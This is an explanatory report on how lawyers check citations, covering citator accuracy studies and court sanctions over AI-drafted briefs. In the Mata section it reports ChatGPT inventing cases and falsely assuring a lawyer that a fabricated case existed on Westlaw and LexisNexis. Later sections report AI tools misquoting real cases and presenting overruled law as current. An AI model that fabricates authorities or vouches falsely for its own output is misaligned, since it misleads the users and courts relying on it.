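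Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, has asked for much less. The day after the state court acted, *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) proposed adding nearly the same words to Rule 11, so that signers would certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She hoped to prevent further standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* reported that the advisory committee was due to consider the idea in October 2026.

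Rule 11(b)(2) covers citations only indirectly. Her addition would fix this, because a lawyer who cited an invented case for a correct argument would then have certified something false. It would be less strict than Florida's version, since lawyers certify under Rule 11(b) only to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. It would not mention overruling either, so the duty to check that a case is still good law would still rest on the words "existing law".

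## How accurate the citators are

Most lawyers rely on a citator to tell them whether a case is still good law, and the publishers encourage them to trust it. Shepard's product page has included the line "Shepardize® and be sure". Few outsiders have tested the citators' accuracy by reading the later opinions themselves. Paul Hellyer, a reference librarian at William & Mary Law School, did so in 2018, in what he believed was the largest statistical comparison of its kind. By his count, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of negative treatments.

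### Hellyer's test of three citators

Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which promotes a rival citator, quotes the study at length. Hellyer started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, published in January 1984. He looked them up in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, and collected the later opinions that at least one of the three had labelled as negative. This gave him 357 citing relationships, each pairing a later opinion with the earlier decision it cites. He then read the later opinions and compared his own assessment with the labels.

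All three services recorded negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They substantively agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40, or 11%.

When the services disagreed, Hellyer relied on his own reading to decide which were wrong. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives the resulting failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A service failed if it omitted a negative treatment, labelled it as neutral or positive, or labelled it as negative but described it incorrectly. BCite's results explain much of the disagreement, because if it was wrong in 72% of the relationships, all three services could have been right in at most 28%.

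Hellyer's rates cover only relationships that at least one service had called negative. He left out all the neutral and approving citations on which no service raised a warning. The rates therefore don't show whether the leading services are right 66% of the time overall, a question the legal research company Midpage asks in a heading of *Future Citators*, a post announcing its own citator.

Most of the treatments he did count were also mild. Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused his data to test language models in *Validate Your Authority*, and found the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the relationships. The later court had limited, distinguished or declined to follow the earlier case in 156 of them. It had overruled or reversed the case, or noted that another court had done so, in only 30.

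### Missing opinions and wrong labels

A lawyer can open an opinion that a citator has mislabeled and find the mistake, but she may never learn that an omitted opinion exists. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed Hellyer's study for Jotwell in 2019, reports that the omitted opinions were unpublished. Courts generally don't treat unpublished opinions as binding, so these omissions might matter less. Hellyer found a bigger problem in how the editors analyzed the opinions they had listed.

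Some of the mistakes were false alarms. Demir and Canbaz describe a case in which the court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler* (1984). At least one citator labeled this as negative treatment of *Kail* itself. A false alarm like this wastes a lawyer's time or leads her to drop a case that is still good law.

The errors about overruled cases were more serious. The U.S. Supreme Court had later overruled four of the decisions in Hellyer's sample. According to Jotwell, each service mislabelled at least one of the four, and one service mislabelled three. So at least five of the twelve labels were wrong. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but Liebert had thought in 1999 that overrulings were the easy ones to recognise.

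They can be hard partly because courts don't always announce them prominently. Demir and Canbaz found opinions in Hellyer's data where the only text that showed the right label was in a footnote.

Hellyer also found that one wrong label can lead to others. Citators use a separate label, "overruling recognized by", when an opinion notes that another court has overruled a case. This label appears 18 times in the data that Demir and Canbaz used, while "overruled" appears six times. Suppose an editor labels a Supreme Court overruling "distinguished", and five later opinions mention the old case as overruled. If the editors who handle those opinions rely on the existing entry, they will see no overruling to recognise and may choose milder labels too. Without a severe label, the case would show a caution instead of a stop sign.

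Repeated labels should protect the lawyer if their errors are independent. A service that mislabelled a third of opinions at random would get all five wrong only once in 243 times. But if the later labels follow the first, one mistake can make all five wrong.

In a 2016 study, Kirschenfeld read 17 later opinions that Shepard's and KeyCite had both ranked as the most negative treatment of an earlier case but had labeled differently. He judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in nine. In one of the opinions, a federal trial court in Ohio had listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 Ninth Circuit decision, among several cases that relied on a theory for awarding legal fees, and had noted that the Supreme Court had since rejected the theory. Shepard's correctly labeled this "questioned", but KeyCite recorded that the Ohio court had "disagreed with" *Brandenburger*. A lawyer in California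 could safely ignore a disagreement from an Ohio trial court, and so could miss the Supreme Court's rejection of the theory. In another of the 17, *Reed v. Reed*, KeyCite showed no flag for a case that Shepard's correctly listed as overruled in part.

The same study also has more encouraging data on the worst cases. It came from Fastcase, whose Bad Law Bot had picked out cases by the courts' stock phrases. Fastcase's staff looked up 3,800 of these cases in KeyCite and found a red flag on 3,465 (91%), a yellow flag on 227 and no flag on 108. Bad Law Bot may have picked out some of the 108 by mistake. When a court has used one of the stock phrases, KeyCite seems to do much better than Hellyer's overall rate suggests.

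### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Hellyer sent his results to all three companies before publishing, and his article describes and answers some of their criticisms. He also expected some readers to suspect that the errors were only his opinion.

Hellyer marked 28 of the 357 relationships as ambiguous because reasonable experts might differ on them, and he accepted more than one label for many of the other 329. Even so, some of the errors he counted are debatable. For example, a bankruptcy court in Illinois refused to follow *In re Matthews*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The correct label in Hellyer's data is "not followed", but Demir and Canbaz think "criticized" is just as defensible.

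Hellyer answered mainly that the citators conflicted with each other as well as with his own judgment. For almost 90% of the labels, at least one citator conflicted with another. He argued that if nobody can settle those conflicts objectively, the labels are just idiosyncratic opinions, and a citator that gives idiosyncratic opinions is not reliable. He also pointed out that none of the services had marked any relationship as open to interpretation.

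This is a good answer to a publisher that presents its labels as facts, but it treats all labels alike. A citator could be reliable about whether a higher court has overruled a case and idiosyncratic about whether a trial judge "criticized" or "questioned" it. Lawyers could accept that. The four Supreme Court cases are more damaging to the publishers, because lawyers need the overruling label to be right and it is less a matter of opinion.

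### What the sample leaves out

Hellyer found his 357 relationships by searching the citators, so his sample excludes any negative treatment that all three missed. Including those treatments would add failures for every service, so the true failure rates are probably higher. For example, if a service failed in 33 of every 100 relationships in the sample, and all three had missed another ten for every 100, its true failure rate would be 43 in 110, or 39%.

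The sample also comes from one federal court in one month, and the cases were more than thirty years old when Hellyer looked them up. An old case has had time to collect many citations, some of which editors handled when Shepard's was still a set of printed volumes. Results might be better or worse for state or recent decisions. The publishers have also had eight years to correct the mistakes he showed them and to change their methods.

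Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a similar scale since. Filevine had good reason to cite newer evidence against its competitors, but in September 2026 it still relied on Hellyer and a 2013 article. Midpage says in its post that it is working with Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab to evaluate its own citator, but gives no results.

### Other comparisons

In 2000, soon after KeyCite appeared, William Taylor compared how complete, current and accurate Shepard's and KeyCite were. By accuracy he meant whether a service identified all the later opinions that damaged a case. Kirschenfeld points out that this measures how much a service finds, not how well it describes what it finds. Taylor reported significant errors, and the publishers answered him in the same journal. According to Kirschenfeld, Taylor and others who compared the services early on advised using both, since each had its own weaknesses.

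A lawyer can limit a citator's results to later cases that concern one headnote, the publisher's summary of a single legal point. In 2013, Susan Nevelow Mart, then director of the law library at the University of Colorado, and her team did this for 90 cases and judged whether the results were relevant. According to Filevine's letter, the results from Shepard's and KeyCite overlapped by only 33%. Relevant cases absent from KeyCite made up 42% of Shepard's results, and relevant cases absent from Shepard's made up 31% of KeyCite's.

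A lawyer who uses only one service is therefore likely to miss useful cases. But Mart counted relevant cases of every kind, including those that approved of the earlier decision, so her figures don't show that either service missed two-thirds of the cases that cast doubt on it. Part of the gap may come from the headnotes, because each publisher produces its own and may divide an opinion into different points.

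The largest recent comparison comes from LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's. *Study Confirms Shepard's® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025) covers 1,000 insurance and construction cases from 2003 to 2023 that were available in both services. The company's researchers counted signals without testing whether they were right, and found that Shepard's gave some analysis for 96.2% of the cases and KeyCite for 17.9%.

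Most of that difference arises because Shepard's marks neutral and positive treatment as well as warnings. LexisNexis reports that Shepard's classed 3.2% of the cases as no longer good law, 0.5% as questioned and 16.3% as having possible negative treatment. These warnings total 20.0%, a little above KeyCite's 17.9%. KeyCite put slightly more cases in the most serious category, 35 against Shepard's 32. Despite the similar totals, the two services may have flagged different cases.

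John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, ran a much smaller test in 2026. According to Ambrogi, he looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, and counted the negative treatments in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. Rizner concluded that a lawyer using either service might miss opinions found in the other. But his figures are consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29 distinct ones, in which case a Westlaw user would have missed one opinion and a Lexis user 16. One case is weak evidence about either service in general, and a longer list is better only if its labels are right.

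### What a second citator adds

Mart thought that redundancy, meaning the use of several research sources, should cure the problem. How far it does so depends on whether the services make the same mistakes. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails in the cases where the first has failed. If each fails a third of the time, the results look like this:

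| How often the second fails when the first has failed | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| One time in three (independent errors) | 1 in 9, or 11% |
| Half the time | 1 in 6, or 17% |
| Always | 1 in 3, or 33% |

Multiplying a third by a third gives the chance that two citators both err only if their errors are independent. At Hellyer's actual error rates for Shepard's and KeyCite, independence would put that chance at about one in eight.

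His figures allow a rough check of that assumption. If the three services had erred independently, all three would have been right in about 12% of the relationships (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.28). They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 11%. The comparison is loose, because services can agree on a wrong label, but it gives no sign that their errors were strongly linked. However, the sample excludes every negative treatment that all three missed, where linked errors would be easiest to see.

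The two citators probably make some of the same errors, because editors at both companies read the same opinions, and an overruling that is obscure to one may be obscure to the other. Checking a second citator also doesn't reveal decisions that undermine a case without citing it.

### A prompt to read

Kirschenfeld concluded that a citator alone cannot show whether a case is bad law, and "certainly cannot say if a case is good law". He argued that a competent lawyer reads every case she cites, so he rejected the defence that even an inaccurate flag is useful because it prompts her to read the case.

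But she would read the old case anyway. The flag points her to the later one, which she might never have found by herself. With *Brandenburger*, for example, KeyCite's description was wrong, but its list included the Ohio opinion, and a lawyer who opened that opinion would have learned that the Supreme Court had rejected the theory.

This works only when the service lists the later opinion and the lawyer opens it. Without a flag, she doesn't know where to start. Kirschenfeld suggests also checking the full list of later citations, flagged or not, for their dates and courts. A lawyer about to base her argument on one old case can at least read the newest opinions on that list from the courts that bind her judge.

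## Which checks failed in AI-drafted briefs

Since 2023, judges have penalised lawyers for filing AI-drafted briefs without looking up the cited cases in a citator or anywhere else. The judges' orders usually set out what was wrong with each citation and how the lawyer explained it, so they are good evidence of how an error got past a professional. They can't reliably show how common such errors are, because a judge writes such an order only after somebody has noticed a problem.

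### Invented cases

In the first widely reported case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year deadline, but his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". The judge had the chat history (Castel, 2023, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*). Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it cited no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

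The citation for one of these invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, included a volume and page number. The page number belonged to a different case, so anyone who opened the volume would have discovered the problem. Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt added a docket number and the names of three real judges, but its wrongful-death claim turned without explanation into a complaint by a passenger who had lost his seat to overbooking.

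Schwartz had run an existence check, and it had worked. He found two of ChatGPT's cases in Fastcase but could not find the full text of *Varghese*. Castel was not certain whether Schwartz searched for *Varghese* before filing the brief or only before filing the excerpts. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases either, Schwartz still assumed that ChatGPT had got them from somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished," he remembered thinking. "Maybe it was appealed."

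Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May 2023 Schwartz offered this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. The answer was worthless as a check whenever Schwartz asked, because it came from the same system that had invented the case.

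In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the lawyer Jae Lee filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions, one of which did not exist. Lee wanted a case that supported using the minimum wage to calculate compensation for an injured worker with no record of earnings. She thought the rule uncontroversial, but after spending considerable time looking for a case that stated it and finding none, she asked ChatGPT, which suggested one. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they cite and thereby confirm their "existence and validity". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* quotes the ruling at length.

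Both lawyers went to the chatbot after an ordinary search had failed. A failed search is some evidence that the case a lawyer wants doesn't exist. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal quoted a bankruptcy court's observation that chatbots are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones clearly satisfy the request.

### Invented quotations

In *Noland*, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the opening brief's 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Sylvia Noland had lost an employment suit on summary judgment, so the judge decided it without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then ran them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

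One issue was whether the trial judge could consider a second motion for summary judgment after another judge had denied the first on procedural grounds. Mostafavi's brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) as barring repeat motions without new facts or law, "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". That described Noland's situation exactly. But the *Schimmel* opinion doesn't mention summary judgment, and the California Supreme Court had rejected her argument in 2005, in *Le Francois v. Goel*. A quotation that fits a dispute this closely deserves suspicion, because the judge who supposedly wrote it was deciding a different case.

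False quotations are among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with the opinion can search it for the words. The brief attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald* (1989), but the appeal judges found that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that opinion. Mostafavi's other AI platforms evidently did not catch these errors. The false quotations sounded plausible, and a chatbot without the text of *Heckert* can judge only whether a quotation sounds plausible.

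The opposing lawyers didn't catch the errors either. They answered Noland's arguments on the merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. But opponents sometimes do notice, as in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over military health coverage. The plaintiff pointed out fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings in a government lawyer's filing, and the court confirmed he was right.

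Mostafavi argued that his legal points were sound despite the "citation irregularities", since other cases supported them. The California Court of Appeal rejected this because his arguments had no merit and because finding the right cases was his job, not the court's.

### Real cases with the wrong holdings

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an identity theft suit, the trial judge sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for failing to investigate the claims. On appeal, the lawyer's colleague, Heather Hersh, filed a reply brief without checking it. Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements in the brief. Three of the quotations, all attributed to page 836 of *Fox v. Vice* (2011), stated much the same rule about legal fees in different words. They look like paraphrases with quotation marks added. A paraphrase can be right about the law, so a reader who knows the subject may see no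 reason to look it up.

Four of the five other misstatements concerned precedents. Hersh's brief cited *Edwards v. General Motors* (1998) on how appeals courts review sanctions imposed without notice or a hearing, but the opinion mentions neither that standard of review nor that kind of sanction. The brief also described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* (1983) as reversing sanctions because there was no evidence of vexatious intent, but the court had affirmed them. The fifth was about the lawsuit's own history. The brief claimed that nobody had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion, but one of the defendants had.

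Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and named several free legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries on three of those sites and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to draft much or all of the brief, but did not establish which product produced the errors.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the AI product used to draft the brief was identified. John Farris was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft. The judges grew suspicious partly because the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

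Every authority cited in Howe's briefs was real, but three quotations were fake, including one attributed to the official commentary on federal sentencing. The judges searched other sources for similar wording and found none, so the quotations didn't seem to be real ones with the wrong citation. Howe's main brief also misstated two holdings. It said *United States v. Washington* (2013) reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. In *United States v. Anthony* (2002), the court did set aside such an increase, but only because of a narrow question about counting. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as finding "no evidence" that the defendant had supervised anyone else, but he had conceded that he did.

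Howe had spent six hours adding to CoCounsel's draft of the main brief but, by his own account, did not adequately verify it. Every citation would have passed an existence check. A word search would have exposed the three quotations, but Howe would have caught the false account of *Washington* only by reading the case far enough to learn who won.

The errors about *Lewis* and *Washington* both made an unfavourable decision look favourable. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but a lawyer is probably less likely to question a mistake that helps her client.

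### Overruled cases

The clearest example of a failed validity check is *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. After Judge Kai Scott found that a defence lawyer, Raja Rajan, had partly violated an order about the exchange of evidence, Rajan filed motions to withdraw from the case and to appeal immediately. He had ChatGPT write both, although he had never used it before, and did not look up the cases they cited.

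Two of them did not exist. A third, *Degen v. United States* (1996), was a real Supreme Court decision about a different legal rule. Two more were real but had lost their force:

| Case | How it lost its force |
|---|---|
| *Dow Chemical Canada v. HRD Corp.* (federal trial court in Delaware, 2009) | In 2012 the same court reversed its own decision and vacated the sanctions order |
| *Eavenson, Auchmuty & Greenwald v. Holtzman* (Third Circuit, 1985) | The Supreme Court overruled it by implication in *Cunningham v. Hamilton County* (1999), and the Third Circuit acknowledged this in *Comuso v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2001) |

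A party must normally wait until a case ends before appealing. Rajan cited *Eavenson* for an exception that let a lawyer who had left a case immediately appeal an order to pay legal fees. *Eavenson* had supported that point, but in *Cunningham* the Supreme Court held that a lawyer's right to appeal such a sanction should not depend on whether he is still in the case. Two years later, in *Comuso*, the Third Circuit declared *Eavenson* "no longer good law" to the extent that it conflicted with *Cunningham*.

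When Scott asked for an explanation, Rajan said *Eavenson* was a "proper citation" that a later court had partially overturned. But he was relying on the overturned part, like a lawyer who cites *Booth v. Maryland* today to exclude evidence of a murder victim's character. Citators have weaknesses, but they were correct here, and Scott noted that a quick look in Westlaw or Lexis would have shown the problems with both cases.

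Scott fined Rajan $2,500 and sent him to a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics. Fourteen months later, in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.*, Scott (2026) sanctioned him again. At the end of the same lawsuit, he had filed an AI-generated motion with at least one invented citation. Scott did not mention any overruled cases this time. By then, a standing order in her court required anyone who used generative AI for citations to disclose it and certify that they had verified each one. Rajan argued that the order did not clearly require "human verification only". He also blamed a deadline, though Scott would readily have given him more time. She fined him $5,000 and ordered more training.

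### From fake cases to subtler errors

The table below sorts the orders by failed check. A dash means that the judges reported no such error.

| Order | Existence | Quotation | Support | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | Failed | Failed | Failed | – |
| *Park*, 2024 | Failed | – | – | – |
| *Bunce*, February 2025 | Failed | – | Failed | Failed |
| *Noland*, September 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | – |
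| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | – | Failed | Failed | – |
| *Farris*, April 2026 | – | Failed | Failed | – |
| *Bunce*, April 2026 | Failed | – | Alleged by opponent | – |

Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that AI errors now often take the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognise than fake cases. *Fletcher* and *Farris* fit that description, but lawyers were already filing briefs with such errors in 2023. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers complained that the few cases they could find from Schwartz's brief did not support it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*, though the fabricated cases attracted nearly all the attention.

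Fake cases still appear, too. Charlotin labels each decision with the kinds of error the court found, and one decision can have several. Of 50 consecutive entries, for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 39 involved something fabricated (usually a case), 21 involved misrepresented sources and 15 involved false quotations. These figures support Elrod's view that subtler errors are common, but not the idea that they have largely replaced invented cases.

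A gradual shift from fake cases to misquoted or misdescribed real ones is still plausible. Products such as CoCounsel use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches real cases from a database and a language model writes its answer from them. The model can still misquote or misdescribe those cases. Since *Mata*, lawyers may also have started confirming that each case exists without reading it. A database of errors identified by judges cannot show how large the shift is, because judges spot fake cases much more easily than misread ones, so fake cases are probably overrepresented.

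### Why outdated authority may be undercounted

Orders that identify an overruled case in an AI-drafted brief seem to be rare. Rodriguez counts overruled cases among the marks of unchecked AI output, but the first *Bunce* order is unusual in naming two and explaining how each stopped being good law. Charlotin labels the problem "Outdated Advice", which Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, describes as covering overturned cases. Only two of the 50 entries from November 2025 have this label, and both involved repealed law instead of overruled precedent. One was filed by a Colorado lawyer in *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, and the other by a self-represented litigant in a Quebec social-assistance case.

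AI tools do treat overruled cases as good law. In a 2024 test described in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law while citing the decision that had overruled it. So there may be few court orders about this mistake partly because judges don't always notice it or write it down.

Lawyers cited overruled cases before chatbots existed, so a judge who finds one has little reason to ask about AI. A nonexistent case with a complete citation is far more suspicious. In the first *Bunce* order and in both of Charlotin's entries, the outdated authority appeared alongside errors more typical of a chatbot. If Rajan had cited only *Dow Chemical* and *Eavenson*, Scott might have denied his motion without anyone learning that ChatGPT wrote it.

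Judges often have to infer AI use from the errors themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 466 (79%) listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. A brief whose only fault is outdated law could easily meet neither condition. Nothing about it suggests AI, and an overruled case is not a hallucination in the usual sense, since it exists and may once have supported the point.

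Judges have also treated outdated citations leniently, which leaves fewer orders to find. Castel noted that under Second Circuit precedent, a merely incorrect statement of law does not violate Rule 11. He also cited *United States v. Salameh* (1993), in which a lawyer supported an argument with a single decision and failed to disclose that a higher court had vacated it. The judge admonished him but imposed no sanction. However, a lawyer does violate the rule if existing cases unambiguously rule out the argument.

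A rough calculation suggests that chatbots should cite overruled cases fairly often, even though most cases never lose their force. In the LexisNexis comparison, Shepard's classed 3.2% of the cases as no longer good law. If a chatbot picked real cases from such a pool without regard to their later history, a brief with 20 citations would include at least one such case about 48% of the time (1 − 0.968²⁰). The true figure could be much lower, since chatbots may favour well-known cases that are still in use, and a red signal often concerns a point the brief doesn't rely on. To measure it, someone would have to run a citator on AI-drafted briefs that nobody has complained about.

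## Whom courts held responsible

Several people often handle a brief before a judge reads it, and each may assume that someone else has checked the citations. When judges found AI-invented citations in such a brief, they had to decide whom to penalise. They mostly agreed that a lawyer who signs without reading has failed in her own duty, but they divided the penalties among drafters, supervisors, firms and clients very differently.

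### An outline that two firms passed along

The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Jackie Lacey, the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide which documents the insurer could withhold.

Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there put the material into the brief. They didn't know that AI had produced it and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

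Wilner found the brief persuasive, so he looked up the decisions it cited. When he couldn't confirm two of them, he emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a revised brief the same day without those two citations and thanked him for catching them. But the revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors, and nobody mentioned AI until Wilner ordered a fuller explanation. The lawyers had addressed only the two citations he asked about, although finding two invented cases was a good reason to check the other 25.

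Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct as a whole was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck the briefs and refused Lacey the documents she wanted. He also ordered the firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs, a total of $31,100. The firms were jointly liable, so the insurer could collect the whole sum from either. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he thought their apologies sincere and regarded the affair as a "collective debacle".

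### Signers and supervisors who did not check

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, three lawyers electronically signed motions that only one of them had read. Rudwin Ayala drafted the motions, which asked the judge to exclude evidence from a trial, and uploaded them to an AI platform that his firm, Morgan & Morgan, had launched. He asked it to "add more case law". Eight of the nine cases cited in the filed motions did not exist. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, and a Wyoming lawyer, Taly Goody, apparently never received copies before filing.

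Morgan and Goody had relied on Ayala's experience. The judge held that they had violated Rule 11 anyway, because a signer who makes no inquiry cannot have made a reasonable one. He thought even a quick look would have raised suspicion. The invented citations lacked page numbers for the cited passages and gave only a year where the usual format for unpublished cases requires a full date. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. In February 2026 a federal court in Kansas also penalised several lawyers who had signed filings in a patent case.

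*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, shows how a review process can miss errors. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for a former head of Alabama's prison system and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors in Reeves's additions, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. The head of the practice group, William Lunsford, never read the first motion and only scanned the second, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it.

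The supervisors were supposed to catch mistakes in the draft, but nobody checked what they added. Five citations were false, and the opposing party, a prisoner named Frankie Johnson, reported them to the court.

Judge Anna Manasco assessed each person separately. She found that Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's policy, and that Cranford had signed without checking. Lunsford had let his name appear on both motions and had not required anyone to verify them. About three hours after she ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, he had also asked to miss the hearing. She reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions. Cranford had added one of the names by mistake. The other lawyer had received drafts by email but had not worked on them, and the record did not show that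 he had authorised the use of his signature.

Manasco also released the firm, Butler Snow, whereas Wilner had made the firms pay and spared the individuals. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks when they used it for research. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no other fabricated authorities.

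The legal basis for the sanctions probably helped Butler Snow too. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it does not apply to motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power, under which she could sanction the firm only if she found bad faith or something equivalent in its own conduct. If Reeves had put the same citations in a brief on the merits, the firm might have had to share the penalty.

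### The disagreement over local counsel

A lawyer from another state can ask a federal court for admission to a single case (*pro hac vice*). These lawyers often work with local counsel, who already belong to that court's bar. Courts disagree about how far local counsel must check the visiting lawyer's work.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find four cases that the city had cited or two that Withers had cited. Each side had a visiting lawyer and local counsel. The visiting lawyers, Kathryn Williams for the city and Kathleen Wilson for Withers, had used AI without checking its output. Their local counsel had not read the filings, which carried their electronic signatures. None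 of the four lawyers knew about the invented cases in their own filings until Aycock ordered them to explain, so neither side seems to have caught the other's.

Aycock found that all four had violated Rule 11, but held Williams and Wilson more responsible because they had drafted the filings. Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports that Aycock disqualified all four and imposed fines totalling $8,000. She also barred the two visiting lawyers from practising in her district for two years.

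An Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, set a lower standard for local counsel. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes the two orders in this family dispute over a winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases. His local counsel, Timothy Murphy, had not signed them. Murphy had said in an email that Brigandi would handle the whole motion, and he gave the first brief a cursory review three days after Brigandi filed it.

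Because Murphy had not signed, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke relied on a local rule that requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate". He found that Murphy had wilfully broken the rule by exercising no oversight, and ordered him to pay part of the other side's legal fees. But he added that participation does not ordinarily require local counsel to confirm that the visiting lawyer's citations are accurate. Aycock did expect the local lawyers in Mississippi, who had signed, to confirm this. Manasco's survey of earlier cases includes *Versant Funding* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida sanctioned local counsel for filing a response without checking it, though he had not helped draft it. A Delaware court chose not to fine local counsel in November 2026.

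Local lawyers who don't sign a brief may avoid Rule 11, but they can still get into trouble if they do nothing.

### How courts calculated the penalties

Clarke took his prices from the Oregon Court of Appeals. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, Lagesen (2025), that court's chief judge, had fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Brigandi's briefs had 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations attributed to real authorities:

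15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $7,500 + $8,000 = $15,500

Clarke did not charge separately for three more quotations attributed to cases that did not exist. He did worry that a fixed price might not deter anyone, since "attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living" and a lawyer might decide that the time saved was worth $500 per invented case. He therefore added the defendants' legal fees of $94,704.38 and divided them between the two lawyers:

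| | Fine | Share of fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigandi | $15,500.00 | $80,498.72 (85%) | $95,998.72 |
| Murphy | – | $14,205.66 (15%) | $14,205.66 |
| Both | $15,500.00 | $94,704.38 | $110,204.38 |

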